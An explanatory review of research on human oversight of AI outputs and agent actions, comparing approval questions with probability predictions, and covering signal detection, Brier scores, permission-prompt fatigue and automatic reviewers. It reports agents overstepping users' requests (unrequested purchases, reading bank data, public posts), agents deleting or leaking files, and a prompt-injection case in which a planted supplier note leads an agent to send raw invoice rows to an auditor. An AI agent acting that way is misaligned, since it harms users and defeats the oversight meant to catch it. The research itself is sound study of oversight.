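# Does asking human reviewers of AI to predict outcomes, instead of to approve or reject, make them more accurate?

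## What changes when the question changes, and how accuracy is measured

Human review of AI means that a person checks what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, before it takes effect. For example, a loan officer reads a recommendation to refuse credit, a moderator looks at a post that software has flagged, and a programmer reads a command that an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by acting on a computer) is about to run. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define such oversight as a deliberate activity aimed at reducing the risks of using an AI system. They describe two steps in oversight meant to catch errors: identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it.

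A reviewer here is any person who checks an AI output or a case and whose answer affects what happens next. Review tools usually combine prediction and approval into one step, in which the reviewer sees the output and approves or rejects it. Reviewers could instead predict an outcome, such as how likely the output is to cause harm, with approval settled afterwards. No known experiment has randomly assigned reviewers of AI outputs either to predict or to approve or reject, and then scored both groups against what happened, so the evidence has to come from similar cases.

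### One output, two questions

Suppose an AI agent that tidies a company's customer database proposes to delete 4,000 records as duplicates. The reviewer might get an approval question (approve or reject?) or a prediction question (how likely is the deletion to destroy a record the company needs within the next three months?).

To approve or reject the deletion, a reviewer must judge both what will happen if it goes ahead and how bad that would be compared with the nuisance of stopping the agent. Two reviewers may both put the chance of a lost record at 15%, yet one approves because duplicates waste money and the other rejects because a lost customer costs more. A reviewer asked for a prediction makes only the first judgment. The prediction question must also be more exact, because nobody can check the answer unless "harm" is defined as a particular loss by a particular date.

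A reviewer can predict three different things. The first is an outcome in the world, such as the company losing a record it needs or a borrower defaulting. The second is whether the AI is wrong, which may not lead to a bad outcome. For example, an agent may mistake 50 distinct customers for duplicates, and nobody may ever miss their records. The third is what other reviewers would say. Anyone can score this prediction within an hour by polling colleagues, but the score measures agreement, and colleagues can all be wrong.

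People switch between these questions without noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) describe a forensic analyst with an AI assistant who has to answer both "Is this a match?" and "Should I trust this output?" *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing marks. So a reviewer may answer a different question from the one on the screen.

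After a reviewer makes a prediction, it has to be turned into a decision. The reviewer can decide, but the decision may not follow from the prediction. Alternatively, a fixed rule can determine the decision, such as "reject anything above 10%". Experimental permission systems for AI agents already use fixed rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants set one standing rule for each category of consequence before a simulated day began, and software judged the agent's actions and applied the rules. Combining a prediction question with a fixed rule also has people set their values in advance, but a person judges each case instead of software.

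### Discrimination and threshold

A reviewer can let a bad output through, which is a miss, or block a good one, which is a wrongful rejection. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, covers both errors. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people overseeing AI. In this framework, each output leaves the reviewer with some amount of suspicion. Discrimination is how well that suspicion separates bad outputs from good ones, and the threshold is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer rejects.

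A stricter reviewer catches more bad outputs and blocks more good ones, without being any better at telling them apart. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, though its overseers were AI models. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's criteria. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had already been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. In the most susceptible model, wrongful rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer. Counting only the errors caught would have missed this increase, because the models caught at least 99% of the planted errors at every level of detail.

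People show a milder effect. Benk and Miller had 290 participants judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some saw an AI recommendation, some had AI tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation, and some had no AI. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those with no AI, while those with only the tools needed about as much. The groups did not differ reliably in overall accuracy or in how well they told sets with a theme from sets without one. When a change of interface or question appears to change reviewers' errors, it may likewise have changed how much evidence they require without making them more accurate.

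### The cost of errors, and a worked example

Where should the threshold sit? Call the probability of harm *p*, the cost of a miss *M* and the cost of a wrongful rejection *W*. Approving costs *p* × *M* on average, and rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Rejection is the cheaper choice when the first quantity is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

reject when *p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

Medicine has used this rule for years. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the patient should have the procedure when the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* applies the same reasoning in reverse. If a man would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate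 cancer but refuse it below that, he regards a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For the database agent, if a harmful deletion is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, the reviewer should reject at any risk above 1/11, about 9%.

Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are bad. The base rate, meaning the share of bad cases, is then 10%. Suppose also that the reviewer's suspicion follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for good outputs and on 1.5 for bad ones. The gap of 1.5 is the reviewer's discrimination. The table shows the errors at two cut-offs and, for comparison, the errors from approving everything.

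| Reviewer rejects when suspicion exceeds | Misses | Wrongful rejections | Total errors | Total cost if a miss costs ten wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 23 | 204 | 227 | 431 |
| 1.25 | 40 | 95 | 135 | 496 |
| (approves everything) | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |

Moving the cut-off from 0.75 to 1.25 removes about 40% of the errors, but the reviewer is no better at telling good from bad, since the gap between them is still 1.5. An experimenter who saw that drop after changing the wording of the question might wrongly conclude that the new wording makes reviewers more accurate. If a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, the change makes things worse, raising the weighted error total from 431 to 496. The two cut-offs break even when a miss is a little over six times as bad. The reviewer in the bottom row makes the fewest errors of all by approving everything.

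Counting errors is therefore a poor way to compare reviewers unless the two kinds of error are equally bad. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof that plain accuracy assumes they are, and reports that it is still the most common measure in papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two large machine-learning conferences. Better discrimination between good and bad outputs can reduce both kinds of error, which moving the threshold alone cannot do. If the gap between good and bad outputs widened from 1.5 to 2 and the reviewer rejected above 1, there would be about 16 misses and 143 wrongful rejections, both lower than in the first row of the table.

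The base rate also affects the share of rejections that are justified. With the cut-off at 0.75, the reviewer blocks about 281 outputs, of which 77 are bad, so roughly one rejection in four is justified. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were bad, the same reviewer would block about 232 outputs to catch 8 bad ones. Someone watching the rejections would conclude that the reviewer had become careless, even though the reviewer was working just as well.

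A discrimination of 1.5 is also high for people judging AI advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on matters from skin cancer to deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person, the person switched to its answer 34% of the time if the AI was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which implies a discrimination of only about 0.4. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often overall, but lost far more by following it on the wrong questions. A better threshold recovers little when the main problem is telling which answers to follow.

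### Calibration and the Brier score

Probabilities also need to be measured for calibration, which is how closely they match how often the events happen. Events that an expert gives a probability of 0.8 should happen four times in five, but *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* notes that stated and actual frequencies often differ. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell bad outputs from good ones. A reviewer who answers "10%" for every one of the 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. Answering "30%" for every bad output and "20%" for every good one would be perfect discrimination with poor calibration.

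The usual overall score is the Brier score, which Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that it captures discrimination and calibration together. If a reviewer gives four outputs harm probabilities of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and only the first turns out harmful, the squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36 and 0.01, and the score is their average, 0.105. Giving all four outputs their base rate of harm, 0.25, would have scored 0.1875.

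Suppose a second reviewer has the same beliefs but may only approve or reject, and rejects any output that seems more likely to be harmful than not. That reviewer blocks the first and third outputs. If we treat the reviewer's rejections and approvals as probabilities of 1 and 0, they score 0.25, which is the share of wrong answers. The prediction group would score better without knowing anything more than the approval group. A fair comparison has to turn the probabilities into decisions first and then weight both groups' errors in the same way.

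Brier scores from different settings are also hard to compare. Answering "10%" for all 1,000 outputs in the worked example scores 0.09, which beats the thoughtful reviewer's 0.105 only because harm is rarer there. *How to measure metacognition* gives the standard breakdown of the score as the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, which is roughly how well the judgments separate cases that turn out differently. The reviewer can't influence the variance, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in the worked example.

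The Brier score rewards honest forecasts, because a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Plain error counting, as *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* notes, depends only on which side of one half the probability falls. The Brier score's weakness is that it isn't tailored to any particular decision. Flores and colleagues show that it averages a forecaster's losses over every possible ratio between the harm of a false positive and the harm of a false negative, including ratios that no doctor or database owner would consider, and they propose a version limited to the plausible range.

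### How a prediction question could help

The most obvious hypothesis is that a prediction question separates facts from values. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) divides decision-makers' errors into four kinds: starting from the wrong base rate, misreading the evidence, updating badly on it, and choosing the wrong action given the resulting beliefs. When reviewers only predict and a fixed rule chooses the action, they can't make the fourth error but can still make the other three. If the hypothesis is right, reviewers' decisions should become more consistent with one another and closer to the right threshold, but their discrimination, or ability to tell good cases from bad ones, should not change. The improvement could be large, because reviewers often have to guess how harmful each kind of error is. Of 39 studies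 of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, Hullman and colleagues found that only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision.

A probability also records how unsure a reviewer is. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people labelling small photographs could spread their belief over several labels. Their first choice matched the reference label about 84% of the time, and one of their first two choices matched it 92% of the time. So when the first choice was wrong, the second was right about half the time, and a single label would not have recorded it. Models trained on these answers needed far fewer annotators. For review, the hypothesis is that recording doubt lets an organisation average several reviewers' estimates, send cases rated around 40% to a second person, or move its threshold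 when the consequences of errors change without having anyone review the old cases again.

Approvals and predictions can both be scored, but reviewers may learn more from seeing their predictions scored. A reviewer who approves ten outputs, one of which goes wrong, learns little from the failure. If the reviewer had instead given that output a 2% chance of going wrong and the others 15%, they could see that they had rated the failed output the safest. If scoring is what improves accuracy, gains should appear only where reviewers get feedback and should grow with practice.

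The last reason prediction might help is that a question about harm may direct attention to consequences. A reviewer asked whether the database deletion will remove a needed record may check which records are on the list. Better attention could improve discrimination, which neither a fixed rule nor a finer scale can do. The closest evidence on AI agents is an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's actions and one version of the interface organised the evidence around cumulative consequences. Every group answered an approval question, so the experiment is evidence about what reviewers look at, but only indirect evidence about the effect of changing the question.

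### How it could fail

People may be poor at estimating probabilities, and under a fixed rule poor calibration does the same damage as a bad threshold. In the worked example, a miss is ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, so the rule rejects outputs with a stated risk above 9%. A reviewer who always states half the true risk will block only outputs whose true risk exceeds 18%, however good the reviewer's discrimination. That is almost exactly the cut-off of 1.25 in the table, the one with the greater loss.

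Giving a graded answer could itself make people less accurate. Double and Birney (2024), in *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, flashed two squares of dots at students and asked which held more. The students were correct 78% of the time with two buttons, left and right, and 75% of the time with four, ranging from "definitely left" to "definitely right". In a second experiment the drop was larger, from 79.2% to 71.3%, and it disappeared when students chose a side first and rated their confidence afterwards. The students saw the dots for a sixth of a second, whereas a reviewer can study a database deletion for ten minutes, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Memory researchers have debated a related question, whether keeping several cut-offs in mind makes people apply each one less consistently, and *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition,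 embrace da* agrees with a re-analysis that found this effect to be very small.

Risk is also only one reason to reject an output. A deletion may be harmless and still breach a promise to customers, and a refusal of credit may rest on an accurate prediction and still be unfair. A reviewer asked to approve or reject can act on such objections, but one who may only state a probability of loss has no way to record them, so the fixed rule will let the output through. If this hypothesis is right, recasting the question should work worst where the objections have least to do with risk.

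Some predictions can't be checked against an outcome. Once a reviewer blocks a deletion, for example, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage. In other cases, people can see the outcome but disagree about what it was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hiring software provider that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness, and raises the question of whether the employer's human overseer would have to follow that standard. Until someone settles that question, there is no correct answer to score the overseer's predictions against.

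The form of the question may also have no effect on discrimination, which is how well reviewers can tell good cases from bad. In Shepherd and Hautus (2024), *New approaches to the single-interval adjustment matrix yes-no task*, listeners tried to detect very faint tones, answering yes or no in one task and on a six-point scale in another. The faintest tone they could reliably hear was statistically the same in both tasks. If reviewing AI is similar, asking for predictions doesn't change discrimination, and any improvement comes from the rule that turns the predictions into decisions.

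## People approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model proposes a step, such as running a command or sending a file. The software around the model carries out the step, and the model uses the result to propose the next one. A single task can take hundreds of steps. A permission prompt interrupts the loop by showing a proposed step to a person, who allows or denies it.

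### When agents ask, and what they show

Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which act on a programmer's computer with the programmer's privileges. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, requires approval by default before it runs a command or changes a file (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic). OpenAI's Codex can work inside a sandbox, a walled-off area where it edits the project's files without approval. It requests approval when it needs to cross the boundary, for example to reach the internet, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents and found that the built-in tools of only three require approval before writing to a file in the user's project. Approval rates from different products are hard to compare because some products request approval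 for far more trivial steps than others.

The approval prompt usually shows the command but not its effect. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. To approve such a request knowingly, the reviewer has to predict what the command will do. One programmer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had approved an action and then watched the agent do something different from what the programmer expected.

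### Approval rates and approval fatigue

Anthropic earlier reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports a rate of 97%. Anthropic interprets such rates as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people approve requests with less and less scrutiny because there are so many.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI figures on a sample of 10,000 Codex actions, of which 720 needed approval. A separate AI agent reviewed those 720 and approved 713, or 99%. The same AI reviewer denied 90% of the bad actions in tests on invented cases where an agent overstepped its instructions,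 which suggests that its approval rate was high in ordinary use because nearly all the actions were acceptable.

An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed.

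Anthropic ran this comparison to support making auto mode the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, so programmers protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so we can't separate their discrimination from their threshold. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users refuse commands overall, their discrimination was about 0.8, compared with 1.5 for the reviewer in the worked example.

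The same gap makes the most striking result about fatigue hard to interpret. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become worse at spotting danger, or readier to approve anything. If they became readier to approve anything, refusals of harmless commands would also have fallen, from 3% to about 0.5% on the same assumptions. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is also between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

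People scrutinise some requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of its individual commands. A plan describes what the work is meant to achieve, which may be easier to judge than a line of code. But plans are also rarer, and users often reject one just to ask for changes, so the difference is weak evidence that people would catch dangerous actions more often if prompts described outcomes.

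Programmers also report paying selective attention. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is an underestimate. Yet 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. These respondents already make a rough prediction of risk to decide which requests to check closely, so they don't look closely at a risky request if they first guess that it is safe.

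Other users turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, reproduces earlier Anthropic figures showing full automatic approval in about 20% of new users' sessions and over 40% of experienced users' sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

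Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them. User review was a factor in 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports counted under both. The researchers link the automatic approvals to decision fatigue, the disputed idea that making many decisions in a row makes later ones worse. Because people post reports when something goes wrong, the reports can't be used to estimate how often review fails, but they suggest two separate problems. Asking for a prediction might help a reviewer who reads a prompt without thinking through its effects. It can't help one who has turned the prompts off, and a question that takes longer to answer could lead more people to turn them off.

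Software is now taking over much of this work. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an automatic reviewer in March, which became the default in August for new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans. In OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions, the automatic reviewer denied 7 of the 720 requests for approval. Codex found a safer route in 4 of those cases, leaving 3 for a person to decide. Someone who gets 3 requests instead of 720 has time to estimate a probability for each. Those 3 actions would also be much harder to judge than the average one, and far more likely to be bad.

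### Showing reviewers the consequence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (November 2026) reports the experiment closest to the question about prediction. It deals with actions that look harmless until the reviewer connects them to something earlier. In its main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can't tell from the request alone that it breaks the user's instruction.

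The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer approved or denied 12 proposed actions, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The next interface added the exact details of the command. The chronological log added the user's original instruction and a full list of what the agent had done. The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, rearranged the facts in the log. It put the user's instruction at the top, linked the earlier steps that mattered to the pending action, and displayed their combined effect directly above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows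 and would go to the auditor if sent, but it did not point out that this broke the user's instruction.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Discrimination | Median time per decision | Brier score of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 16.3 s | .210 |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 23.4 s | .187 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 38.6 s | .164 |
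| Consequence ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 33.2 s | .143 |

The discrimination column comes from applying the worked example's bell-curve model to the approval rates. Reviewers blocked more legitimate actions with each successive interface, which means they became stricter. But discrimination also rose at every step, so strictness explains only part of the fall in unsafe approvals.

Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. Reviewers who have never seen the instruction to send totals only can't know that sending the rows is forbidden, so they miss more unsafe actions. Only the log and the ledger contain the same facts, so only comparing those two can show whether organising the evidence around a consequence helps. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger, a difference of 8.3 percentage points. Under the bell-curve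 model, the ledger group's slightly greater strictness would account for about a third of that difference.

The 120 decisions in each cell came from only 20 people, and the same scenarios recurred, so they carry less information than 120 independent decisions would. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the ledger reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so it may have helped a great deal or not at all. The adjusted estimate for legitimate actions is also uncertain, at 1.7 points fewer approvals with the ledger and an interval from 10.9 points fewer to 7.5 points more. The researchers did not preregister their analyses, which would have meant publicly committing to a plan before seeing the data, and they call the results exploratory. They write that participants "were assigned" to interfaces but do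 not say that the assignment was random.

The ledger group decided about five seconds faster than the log group and answered more comprehension questions correctly (81.7% versus 76.7%), although the interval for the comprehension difference again includes zero. The two groups found the work about equally demanding, and much more demanding than the plain-prompt group did.

The confidence ratings are the only part of the experiment that resembles a forecast. Participants stated how confident they were in their decisions, and the researchers calculated Brier scores, where lower is better, of .164 for the log and .143 for the ledger. Brier scores also improve when people are right more often, so the difference isn't necessarily the better calibration that the researchers describe. If the ratings expressed the chance of having decided correctly, someone who always stated the log group's overall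 accuracy of 77.5% would have scored about .174, and someone who always stated the ledger group's 80.8% would have scored about .155. That gap of .019 is nearly as large as the observed gap of .021, so the ledger group's confidence was hardly any better than the log group's at identifying which of their own decisions were wrong. All four groups gave confidence ratings, so the experiment can't show whether asking for them changes anyone's decisions.

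When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with the ledger and 7 of 30 without it. The researchers suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a consequence that passes through several intermediate files. With only 30 decisions for each interface, an improvement could also have gone undetected.

Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary use. If the volunteers' error rates held where only 10 actions in 1,000 are unsafe, reviewers using the ledger would catch about one more unsafe action than those using the log and block about 16 more legitimate ones. The ledger would be worth having if missing an unsafe action is at least 20 times as bad as blocking a legitimate one, which is plausible for leaked invoices but much less so for a misfiled calendar entry. Real reviewers would probably have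 different error rates. The volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of legitimate actions, whereas Claude Code's users refuse 3% of all actions.

Reviewers can read the consequence of the action in the ledger. With a prediction question, they would not be given the consequence and would instead have to judge, for example, how likely it is that the file contains more than summary totals. The question might direct their attention to the same place, but they would still have to trace the file back to the raw rows, and people with the chronological log often failed to do so even with every fact in front of them. If the ledger's advantage is real and comes from having the tracing already done, a prediction question would not reproduce it.

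On the other hand, a reviewer who has to work out the consequence doesn't depend on software to state it correctly. The ledger relies on a monitor that tracks which files derive from which. In a separate test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. The volunteers saw only correct statements, so nobody knows how many would have noticed a wrong one. The researchers say this needs to be studied next.

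### Rules set in advance

Somebody also has to set the fixed rule that turns predictions into decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports an August 2026 experiment on what can happen when ordinary users set rules for an agent. In it, 113 people in the United States who don't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day. Eleven actions were part of what the user had asked for. The other seven, which the study calls overreach, went beyond the request, for example by buying $12 travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly about the user's trip.

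One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. Another 44 people decided on ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, after an AI model had allowed the other eight, which were routine. The last 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

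The group with rules blocked the least overreach, about 40%, compared with 60% for the group that decided case by case and 54% for the group with the AI filter. After adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the case-by-case group, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. It blocked 14.5 points less than the AI-filter group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed most of the actions the user had requested.

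The rules themselves did little harm. The group with rules let through more overreach than the case-by-case group entirely because its participants approved more of it when prompted. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. Of the 245 overreach actions the group faced, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let through 15. Participants were prompted about the other 199 and approved 133 (67%), while the case-by-case group approved 40% of the same seven actions. If participants with rules had approved each prompted action as often as the case-by-case group did, they would have let through about 39% of the overreach overall, close to that group's 40%.

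Selection could explain at most a small part of why the people who wrote rules approved so much. People who dislike an agent reading their messages may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to see the prompts. But even if every "never" rule stopped an action its author would have denied, and every "allow" rule let through one its author would have approved, people should have approved about 42% of the remaining prompts, not 67%, assuming the groups began alike. The number of prompts doesn't explain it either, since the AI-filter group saw about as many (10 against 10.9) and approved 46% of the overreach. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that the dangerous cases were already taken care of, or choosing "ask" led them to think of a whole category as acceptable in principle. The experiment did not test either idea.

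The study also can't show which feature of the rules mattered, because the three groups differed in when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many prompts they saw. The researcher randomly assigned people only during the first part of recruitment, then added 19 people to the rules group alone. Without those 19, the difference from case-by-case approval grows to 25.0 points, but the rules group has only 16 people. No real money or messages were at stake.

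The most useful finding for prediction questions is that people rarely committed to a rule in advance. Every private-information action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Participants couldn't know that beforehand, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". A fixed rule such as "reject anything above a 10% risk of harm" has no "ask" option, so it would have settled every case, and it is more discriminating than a rule about all spending or all deletion. But users who want to decide case by case may refuse to set such a rule, or may override it when it blocks something they want. Participants' stated preferences were not firm. Of the overreach actions they were later prompted about, 56 matched an example to which they had answered "never" before the simulated day, and they approved 24 of those 56.

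A rule based on the risk of harm would also let through harmless overreach, such as a $12 insurance policy that nobody asked for. Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode, an automatic reviewer, on 52 real actions that had overstepped a user's wishes, and it let through 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the software had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, so a better forecast of damage would not have fixed those errors.

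A prediction question for agents may therefore need to be about the user's wishes. If the reviewer is the user, they could be asked "How likely are you to wish tomorrow that you had refused?", since "Would you object to this?" only repeats the approval question. The outcome is easy to collect by asking the user the next day. The permission-rules experiment collected something close to this. Its last screen listed the actions that had gone ahead and asked participants whether each was fine or not what they had wanted.

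### No direct test so far

None of these experiments varied the question reviewers were asked. A search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment that assigned some reviewers of AI outputs to predict outcomes and others to approve or reject. The consequence-ledger study came closest.

Researchers could easily adapt the existing designs. Anthropic's experiment already inserts a command whose danger is known. Half of the testers could see the usual buttons, and the other half could state the probability that the command would destroy or leak something. The experimenters would then use a threshold fixed in advance to turn those probabilities into decisions. They would have to score harmless commands as well as dangerous ones, and record how long each answer took, because a method that doubles the time per prompt may be impractical in a session with a hundred prompts.

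Outside the laboratory, the main obstacle to scoring reviewers' predictions is that nobody sees what a denied action would have done. An experimental file system built by Zhong and colleagues could partly solve this. It lets an agent run its commands but holds every change to the user's files in a temporary layer until the user accepts or discards it. A reviewer could predict the effect of a command, see which files it actually changed, and still discard the changes. Researchers could then score predictions about rejected commands as well as approved ones, at least for deleted and overwritten files. This would not work for leaks, because nobody can take back a password once the agent has sent it.

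## People judging whether an AI's answer or advice is right

Researchers can score every judgment about an AI's answer to a factual question, because whether the answer is correct doesn't depend on what the reviewer does with it, unlike the effect of a command that the reviewer can block. Several experiments have tested how well people predict when an AI is right, or how using an AI's advice affects their predictions, and most of them asked for probabilities.

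### Estimating the chance that an answer is right

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people in the United States how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. Each person judged 40 answers. Some groups saw multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, answered by the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

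When the models explained their answers in their usual way, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a participant would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Under the bell-curve model from the worked example, that is a discrimination of 0.3 to 0.4. Berger and colleagues found about the same discrimination in people deciding whether to switch to an AI's answer. The tasks differ, but if people could spot errors better than their yes-or-no decisions showed, that should have appeared in the probabilities they gave.

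The probabilities a language model assigns to each possible answer, which users don't normally see, contained information about whether its answer was right. They scored 0.75 to 0.78, a discrimination of about 1.

People were also overconfident. On the questions answered by GPT-3.5, their probabilities differed from the true frequencies by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better. The choice of questions probably exaggerates this. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have trusted them too much. But people also gave wrong answers nearly the same probabilities as right ones, which the choice of questions can't explain.

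In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw answers with a long explanation, a short one or none, and with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their scores on this measure, called discrimination, were 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People gave lower probabilities when the model wrote that it was "not sure". When the researchers kept only the judgments where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, both calibration and discrimination improved. A reviewer may therefore gain more from seeing the model's own confidence than from being asked a different question.

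On the multiple-choice questions, participants also picked an answer after stating a probability. They picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Even the matched wording didn't improve their choices, because recognising a doubtful answer is little help to someone who doesn't know a better one. It would be more useful to a reviewer who can block the answer or pass it to an expert.

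### Predicting before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's estimate before making their own may not think much for themselves, so a common proposal is to have them commit to an estimate first. Green and Chen tested this in 2019, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, with risk algorithms like those courts and lenders use. They recruited 1,156 people online to estimate how likely defendants were to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial, and 732 to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. Each participant gave estimates for 40 real cases, in steps of 10 percentage points, and earned more for a better Brier score.

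Some participants never saw the algorithm's estimate, some saw it along with the case, and those in the "update" condition made a prediction before seeing it and could then revise. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better (Green and Chen report one minus these figures). The last row, included for comparison, is calculated from the share of cases that turned out badly, which was 32% for defendants and 26% for loans.

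| Who predicted | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.250 | 0.243 |
| People who saw its estimate with the case | 0.226 | 0.198 |
| Update condition, first answer | 0.228 | 0.201 |
| Update condition, final answer | 0.218 | 0.187 |
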